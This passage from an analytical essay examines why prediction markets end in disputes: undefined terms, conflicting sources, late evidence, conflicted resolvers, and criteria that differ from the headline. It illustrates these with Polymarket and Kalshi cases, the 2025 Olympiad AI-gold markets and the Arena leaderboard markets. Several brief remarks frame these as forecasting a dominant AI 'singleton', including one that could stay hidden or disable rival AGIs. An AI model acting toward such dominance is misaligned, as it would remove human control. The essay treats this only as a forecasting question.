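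A menswear commentator told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. Even an expert who could see the outfit clearly couldn't resolve the market, because the question's writer hadn't chosen between the technical definition and ordinary usage.

### Strategy's bitcoin sale in 2026

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for buying and holding bitcoin. Polymarket had a market on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. The market would resolve Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on that date, and No otherwise, according to the rules quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The primary source was information from the company and the public record of bitcoin transactions, with credible reporting as a backup.

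On 1 June, Strategy told the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million. The market was still open, and the price of Yes rose from 10 cents to about 80 cents. One trader spent about $530,000 on roughly 700,000 Yes shares, at around 76 cents each, expecting to collect $700,000.

Polymarket then added a note saying that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation "does not qualify". The price of Yes fell below one cent within seconds. Two proposals to resolve the market as No were both disputed, and the final vote was No. Galaxy puts the trading volume at $301 million.

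The argument for Yes is that the rules, as written, required a sale by the deadline but didn't require it to be public by then. The argument for No is that a market can't resolve on information that didn't exist at the cutoff. Galaxy considers that a good-faith argument but points out that it wasn't in the rules, and calls the note a retroactive rule change. Galaxy held Yes shares, so it had a financial interest in this view, but its reading of the text is hard to fault. If a sale had to be public by the deadline, one made on the last evening could count only if the company announced it, or someone found it in the transaction record, within hours.

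The markets in the same series with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December resolved Yes without dispute, because the answer was the same whether the sale or the disclosure counted. In July, two holders of Yes shares sued Polymarket and its chief executive in New York, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026). They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, among other things.

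### Student debt on Kalshi

The rules of Kalshi's market on whether the US government would forgive student loan debt defined broad-based relief and required the forgiveness to come through a law or an executive order. In August 2022 President Joe Biden announced a large cancellation plan, but it didn't count under the rules because the Department of Education was to carry it out under powers it already had. Traders who had bet on the headline lost money, and Kalshi later changed the market's page to make the requirement more prominent.

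The meaning of the rules was in little doubt, but people complained that they left out the most important event they were supposed to cover. The headline was less clear than it looked. Courts blocked the plan before it cancelled any debt, and the Supreme Court struck it down in June 2023, so someone who took "forgiven" to mean that borrowers owed less money could also have defended a No.

### Five causes

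**An undefined term** caused the suit dispute. The same problem affected a Polymarket market on whether Joe Biden would be "senile" during a debate, which UMA voters resolved as 50–50 because nobody could verify it. In June 2026, the word "permanent" in a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran led to a dispute over whether an interim agreement was enough (Dina 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

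Defining a term can also shift the dispute to a word in the definition. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion" of the country. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured Maduro, and the US government announced it would run the country. The market resolved No, on the grounds that the United States didn't seem to be trying to control territory. Most definitions of a singleton also depend on the word "control."

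**Conflicting sources** caused the Venezuelan dispute. Naming a single source prevents this but makes the result depend on that source's reliability. Polymarket used the Institute for the Study of War's map to decide whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Shortly before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. After the market resolved Yes, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute said it had not approved adding it.

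**Late evidence** caused the Strategy dispute, but evidence can also come too early. Kalshi's market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes, without labeling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the preliminary number. In other cases, it is hard to establish when the event happened. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes traders arguing over whether Iran's supreme leader was "out" by 28 February, with more than $115 million in bets.

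**Resolvers with a stake in the result** can turn any of these problems into a fight over money. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a stake in the result, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. Barron's (2026) found conflicts much more often, in 36 of a random sample of 50 votes. Some voters in those 36 had active bets on the market, and they always voted the way they had bet. This doesn't prove that they voted dishonestly, since someone who believes the answer is Yes might both bet on it and vote for it, but nobody can tell which voters were honest.

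The clearest breakdown was over a Polymarket market on a US–Ukrainian minerals deal. In February 2025, voters decided that an apparent agreement didn't count. According to *Mantic Monday*, holders of Yes shares tried again in March, when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. With two minutes left, an employee recommended No. It was too late to change the outcome, so Polymarket switched its recommendation to Yes, and Yes won with 99% of the vote. Anthis's bet on the Manifold singleton market creates a similar but smaller conflict.

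**Criteria that differed from the headline** caused the student debt dispute. In an older case, a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department refused to comment for national security reasons, so the market resolved No.

Unlike the other causes, drift can occur even when the rules are clear. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil (2021) calls such a question misaligned rather than ambiguous. According to Gil, if forecasters notice the gap between the rules and the question's intent, they forecast how the rules will literally be applied, and the person who asked learns less about what they wanted to know. If forecasters don't notice, they lose money or points, but their forecasts are still informative. The North Korean market probably gave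 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a launch, because traders had assumed that the Pentagon would confirm one.

### How much ambiguity matters

The pseudonymous writer aphyer, a trader who works in finance, argues that an ambiguous market measures the wrong thing, because traders who can't tell from the rules how it will resolve have to predict how its resolver will decide. In a Manifold market on whether Russia would use chemical weapons in Ukraine, for example, an attack might lead each side to blame the other. If serious money were at stake, a hedge fund would study whether the market's creator sympathized with Russia or Ukraine.

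The Strategy market is an unusually clear example. After the company's filing, everyone knew that it had sold bitcoin before the deadline, yet the price went from about 80% to less than 1% as traders changed their expectations of how the resolver would rule. Traders also make the opposite error. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on US action in Iran that fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation for the crew of a fighter jet didn't meet the criteria. It resolved Yes. A standard statistical test would class the buyers of No as unskilled, although they had followed the public evidence and misjudged only how the resolver would read the rules.

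One critic of aphyer's argument thinks that about 5% of markets could end in dispute without much harm. A trader with 10,000 positions might see 500 resolve oddly, but the gains and losses would mostly cancel out. Traders could treat the risk as a cost and demand slightly better prices.

In reply, aphyer imagined a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. The market could price it, but if the price fell, nobody would know whether Google was in trouble or its chief executive was losing hair. The critic answered that ordinary share prices also move for unrelated reasons, and that people can usually find out why.

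The critic is right that resolution problems average out for a trader with thousands of positions. They don't average out for someone who looks up a single forecast on a singleton, so aphyer's objection applies fully to that person. Resolution problems are probably also more common for AI questions, if Pfau's guess about how many of them are ambiguous is even roughly right.

When an unclear market is voided, everyone gets their money back, but aphyer points out that this can still hurt people who trade in several markets at once. Suppose two markets cover nearly the same question. A trader buys Yes in one for 40 cents and No in the other for 50 cents, expecting to receive $1 whatever happens. If the event occurs but the first market is voided, the trader gets back 40 cents from the first and nothing from the second, for a loss of 50 cents. Gil describes a partial solution from Augur, another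 prediction market, where traders could buy shares that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. Others could also use the price of those shares to spot bad wording.

### More rules or better principles

Question writers can reduce ambiguity by writing longer rules. Metaculus, whose guidelines Gil quotes at length, tells writers to define their terms, consider edge cases and name a fallback in case the source disappears. Critics agree that this removes ambiguity, but say it adds complexity and that every extra condition is another way for the rules to differ from the headline. Their main example is the student debt market. Long rules also take time to write and read, so people ask and answer fewer questions. This is one reason Manifold lets its users keep questions informal.

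The critics have some statistical support. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* finds that each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules is associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. If that holds across the range, rules that are five grades harder have nearly three times the odds. This is only a correlation, and contentious subjects may simply need more difficult rules. But it doesn't support the idea that careful legal drafting can eliminate disputes.

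David Manheim, who studies forecasting, compares the choice between rules and principles for resolving questions to a similar choice in accounting. American accounting relies on many detailed rules, while international standards rely more on broad principles, such as giving an accurate picture of a company's finances. Detailed rules are predictable and suit a system in which people don't trust those who apply them, but each new situation can open a loophole. Principles adapt better but require a trustworthy judge. Manheim thinks forecasting platforms have put most of their effort into rules and left the principles unstated.

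Manheim proposes using the question author's intent to choose between readings when the wording is ambiguous, but not to change the result when the wording is clear. Authors can also word the question to fit their intent from the start. "Will Democrats pass H.R. 2280 with 51 votes in the Senate?" is easy to resolve, but the answer is No if Congress puts the same gun control measures into a different bill. Asking about "a bill such as H.R. 2280" is vaguer but closer to what most readers want to know.

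One objection is that people disagree about which wording is clear. A commenter recalled a question that had seemed completely unambiguous to its author but not to another forecaster, and doubted that a flexible approach could work beyond a small group of like-minded people. The disputes support this objection. In the Venezuelan case, for example, both sides thought the rules supported their position.

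Another suggestion is to build up precedents, as courts do. After the Venezuela dispute, a platform could announce how it will treat fraudulent elections unless a market's rules specify otherwise. Precedent did little to settle the suit market, where it was one of the two things that divided voters. It is also easy to misapply. Polymarket had one market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal and another on whether the deal would be signed, so an unsigned agreement could count in the first but not the second.

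### Councils and other judges

When resolving a question requires judgement, it matters who judges. Some question writers propose a resolution council, a standing group of trusted people who agree in advance to investigate a question and publish their best estimate. This lets them ask about things that no source reports. One question drafted for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China will probably not publish the figure, so a council would have to estimate it.

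A council works best when its members will know more at the deadline than forecasters know today. The same set of drafts includes a question on how much extinction risk a much larger training run would bring, but expresses doubt that a council would help, since its members might know no more than the forecasters. Many questions about a singleton would fall between these two cases. A council in 2040 could look at who obeys whom, though it too would fail to detect a hidden singleton.

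Gil adds that if the judge is trusted and a writer can't find criteria that fit the intended meaning, it may be better to leave room for interpretation and let the judge follow the spirit of the question. That room also makes it easier for a dishonest judge to cheat. In 2021, Gil expected competition between platforms to keep judges honest, because forecasters would leave a corrupt platform. The findings about UMA voters make that look optimistic, since Polymarket continued to grow while people with bets were deciding disputes.

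AI models could also judge how markets resolve. *SoK* (2025) cites a study in which language models answered 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3% accuracy, including 99.7% in sports and 84.3% in politics. Today's models are much stronger, but that won't remove the difficulty, because accuracy here means agreement with the official result. A model that had answered Yes on Strategy's sale would have been marked wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes using models as a middle layer and still sending truly ambiguous cases to people. Models may be more useful before a market opens, since they can list hundreds of edge cases. For questions about AI power, an AI judge could also have a conflict of interest.

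### Which remedy fits which dispute

| Remedy | Venezuela | Suit | Strategy | Student debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More precise wording at launch | yes | probably | yes | only if it also covered other legal routes |
| Intent decides when wording is unclear | only if the author had stated it | only if the author had stated it | probably | no |
| No changes to the rules after launch | no | no | yes | no |
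| A council whose members have no bets | a more trusted verdict, but no clearer rule | a more trusted verdict, but no clearer rule | probably | no, unless it could override clear rules |

One more sentence in the question would have prevented the Venezuelan dispute, as Manifold's version showed. The suit market needed to specify the technical or the everyday meaning of "suit", for example by listing five newspapers and requiring three of them to call the outfit a suit. Forecasters would then have been predicting editors' word choices, but the question would have made that clear.

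In response to the Strategy dispute, Galaxy recommends that every market state whether it depends on an event or on confirmation of it, and that nobody be allowed to change this after people have placed bets. Galaxy also sensibly wants voters with a position to recuse themselves, but this might not have changed the result, because voters without a position would have had the same reason to follow Polymarket's note. An event-based rule also needs a second date, by which the evidence must appear. "Sold by 31 May, according to information published by 30 June" would have been enough.

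The student debt market is the hardest to fix. Its wording was clear, so the result would have stood under Manheim's principle or before a council that respected the rules. The writer had to catch the problem beforehand by listing the ways a president might cancel debt and checking each against the criteria. Biden's plan would have counted if the criteria hadn't required a law or an executive order. The writer would then have had to decide whether an announcement was enough or borrowers' balances had to fall, and in 2022 those two versions would have resolved in opposite ways.

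## Markets on AI gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Before the 2025 contest, several platforms had differently worded questions on whether an AI would win a gold medal. Two AI systems reached the gold threshold in the same week. Some questions resolved Yes and others resolved No, although hardly anyone disputed the scores.

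### The scores and the graders

An experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. That was exactly the minimum for gold, which about a tenth of the human contestants won (Davies, 2025).

Only DeepMind had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI ran its model on the published problems and had three former medallists grade each proof. It announced its score on Saturday 19 July, while DeepMind waited until Monday, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Anyone resolving a market with a deadline of 20 July would have had only OpenAI's own grading as evidence.

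In the table, "resolved" marks an official result. The other entries give a later price, a forecast or what the rules imply.

| Question | What had to happen | Who or what decides | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold, any Olympiad to 2025 | An AI built before the contest gets gold under its time limits | Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano acknowledges it | Resolved Yes |
| Manifold, time limits | Gold in 2025 in the time students get, reported within a month | Reports in reliable publications | Terms met by 21 July, which implies Yes |
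| Manifold, public access | Gold in 2025 by an AI that some outsiders could already use | The market's author | Resolved No on 29 July |
| Polymarket | An AI gets a gold medal by the end of 2025 | The websites of two AI challenges | Yes later traded at 0.1 cents, which implies No |
| Metaculus | An open-source AI wins gold | Metaculus administrators | Still open after July 2025, with an estimate of 15 August 2026 |

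### The Yudkowsky and Christiano forecasts

The first market grew out of an argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects smoother AI progress than Yudkowsky does. They exchanged forecasts in November 2021, and Christiano recorded them a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

Yudkowsky first gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for an AI that could earn gold. He then noticed that developers had to make the AI open source before the first day of the contest, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging the claim true even if the technical capability existed. Setting that condition aside, he kept his forecast at more than 16% that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano gave 8% for gold and 4% for solving the hardest problem.

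Yudkowsky was right to drop the condition. Both systems that reached gold were private, so his correct forecast would have been counted as wrong under the original rule.

The new wording left another gap, because a capability that exists by the end of 2025 could belong to an AI built after the July contest. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a new OpenAI model could settle the market by solving the 2024 problems. Some thought this should count if the model had never seen those problems. Others pointed out that the description required an AI built before the contest, and one trader put 10,000 units of play money on No. Christiano, the resolver, happened to be available to join the discussion, and he ruled that he would judge only the 2025 Olympiad, and only a system built before it.

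After OpenAI's announcement, the price rose to 93%. One commenter thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards, but Christiano confirmed that it counted, and the market resolved Yes.

Christiano had proposed scoring the forecasts in bits, where one bit doubles a forecaster's credibility relative to the other. He treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%. The result earned Yudkowsky

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

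If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. Both forecasts were poor in absolute terms. Yudkowsky's Brier score was about 0.71 and Christiano's about 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The forecast on the hardest problem turned out better for Christiano. He had defined the hardest problem by a mechanical rule that picked problem 6 unless the subjects of problems 3 and 6 suggested otherwise. He would have preferred to choose after seeing the exam but thought it better to commit to a procedure. A commenter warned that a problem can be hard for people but easy for machines, and gave the example of a 2005 problem that the right software could prove in one line. In 2025 neither system solved problem 6. Mowshowitz considers the overall result less than clear-cut because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem.

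The forecasts were also only loosely connected to what the two men disagreed about. Christiano wrote that an AI gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden jump in AI capability, from 30% to 50%. That matters for the dispute over one AI or many because a single system would most easily outpace its rivals through a sudden jump. But he also described the question as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

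Yudkowsky had suggested events more relevant to the dispute, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end of the world was close. They ended up with a question they could settle but that was less relevant to their dispute.

### Time limits and public access

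At the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had rules written with that result in mind. It allowed formal or ordinary language and unlimited computing power, but gave the AI the same time limits as the students and barred it from the internet. It also required a reliable publication to report the result within a month of the contest.

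The author didn't require the AI to be open-source because most leading models are closed, and the requirement would have excluded the systems most likely to succeed. Commenters objected that without it, a developer could adjust its system after reading the problems, or try many versions and report the one that worked, and outsiders would have to trust the developer's account. The author accepted that some cheating was possible but argued that the rules balanced the risks of a false Yes and a false No about as well as they could.

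Most of this mattered little in 2025 because DeepMind's result was officially graded. If OpenAI had been the only company to take part, traders might have had to decide whether a newspaper story about the company's own grading counted as a reliable report of a gold score.

Mowshowitz quotes a broader warning from the mathematician Terence Tao, who imagined giving a team of students extra days, letting them work together, giving them hints, submitting only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdrawing the team if it failed. A team that might miss bronze under normal conditions could reach gold under some of these. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose method had not been disclosed before the contest. Mowshowitz replied that such details matter for comparing one model with another, but that nearly all students would still score zero with most of these advantages.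 Both points are sound, but Tao's is a problem for a market with a cutoff at 35 points, because small changes in conditions can move a score past the cutoff without much change in what AI can do.

The market on public access, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), had this problem. To keep information about the contest from reaching the AI, its author required a model that at least some people outside the developer had been able to run. In an independent test, no public model came close to gold, and the author resolved the market as No ten days after OpenAI's announcement.

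A trader objected that researchers had just published a method for getting gold-level answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The market's author answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times, and argued that anyone who knows the solutions can nudge a model towards them or, in the extreme case, paste them into the prompt. The author offered that, if the same prompts took the same models to gold or near it in 2026, Yes bettors would get twice what they would have won. That is a better test than arguing over the 2025 prompts, because nobody could have fitted those prompts to problems that didn't exist yet. But the offer came after the market had resolved, and the original rules didn't specify how much help a user could give.

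### Polymarket's two sources

Under Polymarket's rules, the market would resolve to Yes "if any AI gets a gold medal" at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. The rules then listed two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), with a Yes if either site showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

Neither the Grand Challenge nor the AIMO Prize was set up to report what happened in July. The Grand Challenge was barely active. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* of the community that uses Lean, a proof-checking language, one participant called it "sort of dead" that month, and another said that its formal rules had never been officially established. The AIMO Prize was active but had different criteria. The trading firm XTX Markets created it in 2023 as a $10 million fund to encourage open development. Its $5 million grand prize is for the first "publicly-shared"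 model capable of gold, in the words of the Oxford Mathematical Institute. The AIMO Prize also proposed to base the award on performance in a competition it had approved. OpenAI and DeepMind had used unreleased models at a different event.

So the choice of source restored the open-source condition that Yudkowsky had removed in 2021. The market data site Struct recorded 929 traders and about $1 million in volume, with later trades in Yes shares at a tenth of a cent. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, and was priced at about 30 cents.

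Before the contest, a trader on Manifold noticed that real-money markets stood near 30% while Manifold was near 70%. Another guessed that the money markets were about an open-source AI. If both prices were reasonable, and the money markets could resolve Yes only if an AI reached gold, the implied chance that the named bodies would recognise a gold score was

0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43.

Someone who saw only the 30% could easily have taken it for doubt about whether AI was good enough at mathematics.

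Polymarket reused the same wording for 2026. In July of that year, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored a perfect 42. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company promised to release it as open source "in the near future". Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes trading at 82 cents when total volume was about $6,000. Later, with volume at about $10,000, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* showed Yes at 15% to 22%, even though the perfect score was known and exceeded what the headline required. The market was so small that a few traders could have caused the fall, but the most likely explanation is that traders had finally read the sentence about sources.

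### How common ambiguity is

The difference between 70% and 30% gives a sense of scale for Pfau's guess that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% on Manifold are significantly ambiguous. Pfau is an experienced forecaster, but these are personal estimates, not based on a sample or count.

Pfau's main example was AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Most questions about them don't specify whether a model may search the web, or answer many times and submit the most common answer. Pfau thought it would be quite easy to halve the rate of ambiguity but hard to get it down to 5%. Pfau suggested that Metaculus assign a moderator who knows the usual problems with benchmarks, and that Manifold keep a feed of well-defined questions chosen by its users.

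The measured rates are far lower, but they count disputes rather than ambiguous questions. The 0.31% dispute rate in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* covers every subject and misses ambiguous questions that events happened to settle clearly. If a third of questions had a serious gap in their wording, and events fell into that gap one time in twenty, fewer than 2% of questions would end in a dispute, even though the gaps affected forecasts on a third of them. Nobody appears to have counted ambiguous AI questions directly. A researcher could do so by asking several readers to resolve the same questions under a set of imagined outcomes and recording how often they disagreed.

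### From a mathematics contest to one AI or many

Although the Olympiad had a marking scheme, experienced graders and a published threshold, forecasters still had to settle who could use the AI, when it had to exist and whose verdict counted. A question about a dominant AI requires the same decisions, but there is no marking scheme, group of experienced graders or published threshold to rely on.

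Access would matter more for a singleton question, because a developer with a decisive lead might have good reasons to hide it. OpenAI announced its gold within days, but said it wouldn't release a model that good at mathematics for several months. A question limited to public models could resolve No while a private system was already ahead of everyone. If it also covered private models, the resolver might have to rely on the developer's own account. A system could also become dominant long before anyone could show it, so the rules would need one deadline for dominance and another for the evidence.

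Certification is harder to plan for. The Olympiad didn't grade AI systems when Yudkowsky and Christiano made their forecasts. DeepMind's chief executive called the companies the Olympiad graded in 2025 the "inaugural cohort". Polymarket's list named two bodies that ran their own AI challenges, but the most authoritative verdict came from a third. A question that runs for decades should therefore let the resolver use a new body of similar standing, and state what that body would have to find.

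A trader on the market with time limits asked whether the winner had to be a single AI or could be a combination of several models. The market's creator replied that any AI system would count, since many already consist of smaller ones. DeepMind's winning system explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answered. The distinction made no difference for a gold medal, because the graders saw only one set of proofs, but it could decide how a question about one AI or many resolves.

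## "Best AI model" markets and measures of concentration among developers

Polymarket runs monthly markets on which company has the best AI model. Each resolves from a public leaderboard called Arena, as it stands at noon New York time on the last day of the month. Anyone can look up the answer, so these markets avoid most arguments about who may certify a result and come close to passing the clairvoyance test. But they measure which chatbot users like best at one moment, which is weak evidence of whether one developer is increasing its lead over the others.

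### How Arena picks a winner

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows a user two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. Its operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from head-to-head results. On Arena's scale, a model with score *a* beats a model with score *b* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) / 400)).

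In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's best model had 1527 points and Meta's had 1511, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rankings. A gap of 16 points means users would prefer Google's model about 52 times in 100.

Users tend to like long, well-formatted answers, so Arena also publishes a version of the list with "style control", which adjusts the scores for length and formatting. When Arena introduced it, small models such as GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The order also depends on which features Arena chooses to adjust for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also controlled for emoji and a cheerful tone, and the order changed again.

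Polymarket has run a separate market for each version. For June 2026, *Which company has best AI model end of June?* used the list with style control off and had 7,380 traders and $5 million in volume. *Which company has top AI model end of June?* used the list with style control on and had 1,747 traders and $1 million in volume. The two markets could resolve to different companies on the same day, although their titles differ only in the words "best" and "top" and in the bracketed note "Style Control On" after the second.

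The larger market is also easier to misread. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, which reproduces the rules of a 2025 market, describes style control on as LMArena's default setting. In August 2025, CSET's *Worth Knowing* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5 had taken the top spot on LMArena. But Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* specified style control off, so a trader who bought OpenAI shares on that news still had to check the list with that setting.

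### Ties, ranks and outages

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces the October 2025 rules, which picked the company with the highest-scoring model and broke ties alphabetically. A tie between Google and xAI would have gone to Google, though Google won outright. The June 2026 rules order models by rank, then by score, including any unrounded values behind the displayed figures, and use alphabetical order only if a tie remains.

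The change from score to rank probably doesn't affect which model wins. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), a question on another forecasting platform, calls the column "Rank (UB)". Under that method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margin of error, so several models can share first place. The model with the highest score is always among them, because no model can beat it. Score then breaks the tie, so the winner is the same as before. Using unrounded values makes more difference, because it leaves almost no ties to be broken alphabetically.

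Such ties occur. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1512 points on 22 November, while IT之家 gave them 1513 and 1511 for the same week. The models were competing for third place, but in a race for first, a one-point difference between two readings of the page could have decided a market under the old rules.

Other question writers handle ties differently. Good Judgment Open breaks them by score and then by number of votes. In Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, a tie for first is enough for a Yes, so two companies can both win. Polymarket wasn't fully consistent, because a placeholder in its June 2026 group, shown in Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model*, still had the old wording about scores.

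If Arena is offline at noon, the market stays open until the site returns. If it never returns, the June 2026 rules call for "another resolution source" without naming one. Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?*, which is about individual models instead of companies, resolves to "Other" in that case. That rule is clearer, but it would pay people who bet on an unlisted model even if everyone knew a listed one was best.

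Arena is more likely to change than to disappear. It had moved to a new web address by March 2026, but the rules for the June market still gave the old one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many changes to the votes behind the scores. On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and it planned to add older ones, going back to March, over the following month. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier conversation, so Arena corrected for both biases. Traders in the June market were therefore betting partly on how Arena processed its data.

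Kalshi has a similar market that resolves to the company with the best coding average on 31 December 2026 on LiveBench, a set of tests whose operators regularly rewrite the questions. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that if a company without a contract wins, all nine contracts pay nothing. In August, a model from one such company, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place. A panel of eight gave companies without a contract a 9.5% chance of winning, and on that forecast the fair prices of the nine contracts add up to 90.5 cents.

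### Private testing

A developer can improve its position by testing several versions of a model privately and releasing the one that voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that this biases the scores, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes an unbiased sample of results and developers published only their best. It identifies Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries and reports that one company tested 27 private versions before a release. In a simulation, choosing the best of 10 versions raised the top score by about 100 points.

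LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink to zero as new votes arrive. It also points out that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

The size of the gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. If the 10 versions are the same model, their scores differ only through sampling error. Google's leading model had a margin of error of 10 points in November, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 and a gain of about 8 points. The operators are right that 100 points is far too high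 for identical versions. Different versions could produce a larger gain, but part of it would be a real improvement in pleasing voters.

Willison was disappointed that the operators' first public replies skipped the cherry-picking problem, which gives developers an incentive to game the list. The longer reply does address it, but even their own figure of eleven points is large enough to matter for a market. It is more than twice the gap between Meta's best model and Anthropic's in November, and about two thirds of the gap between Google's and Meta's.

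Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release and hasn't yet received enough new votes. Polymarket's June 2026 rules don't exclude preliminary scores, so a model released a few days before the deadline could win with one.

### What a price of 70% means

On 13 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, and OpenAI less than 1%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Google already held first place, so traders were mostly betting on whether another company would overtake it in the next 18 days.

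The 1% for OpenAI doesn't measure the quality of its technology. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found that OpenAI's models did better in standardised tests than in users' votes. A market like this also has to resolve to one winner every month, whether the gap is 1 point or 500, and even if fifty companies have nearly equal models.

Prices are also less informative for markets that resolve further ahead. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had only 89 traders and $10,000 in volume when a data site recorded it.

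### The lead in months

A developer's lead in months is a better sign that it is pulling ahead. This lead is the time the second developer needs to match what the leader has already done. It resembles LT, the lag between the first AGI and the next in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality. If that lag is two months and a defence takes one month to prepare, the first AGI would have to disable its rivals in less than three months.

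One way to measure a developer's lead is to count the days until another developer matches its score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 joined Arena's text list in first place on 25 September 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon joined on 30 September and passed it, so Anthropic's lead lasted five days, or four by 杨's count. No other developer had matched Argon's starting score of 1525 by 22 November, so Google's lead was at least 53 days. But Argon's score had fallen to 1520 as more votes came in, and its margin of error overlapped with that of Meta's best model. Someone who treats overlapping scores as equal would say Meta had already caught up.

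Another way is to divide the gap in scores by the speed of progress. Google was also first on 10 November 2025, with 1452 points. Its best score rose by 75 points over the next year, or about 6 points a month, so a 16-point gap equals a little over two and a half months of progress. This works only if scores a year apart are comparable, which is doubtful given how often Arena has changed its methods.

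The same calculation works with the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* gives that model a score of 150, which ranked first of 136 models in August 2025. An xAI model from the month before scored 147. GPT-5 has since fallen to 71st of 242, and the best score is now 173. If that 23-point rise took about 15 months, the best score rose by about 1.5 points a month, and OpenAI's three-point lead over xAI equaled about two months of progress.

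The leader also depends on the test:

| Measure, late 2026 | Leading developer | Next developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena, text (16–22 November) | Google, 1527 | Meta, 1511 |
| Arena, web development (16–22 November) | Anthropic, 1824 | Google, 1769 |
| Arena, agents (16–22 November) | Anthropic, 27.4% | Google, 18.3% |
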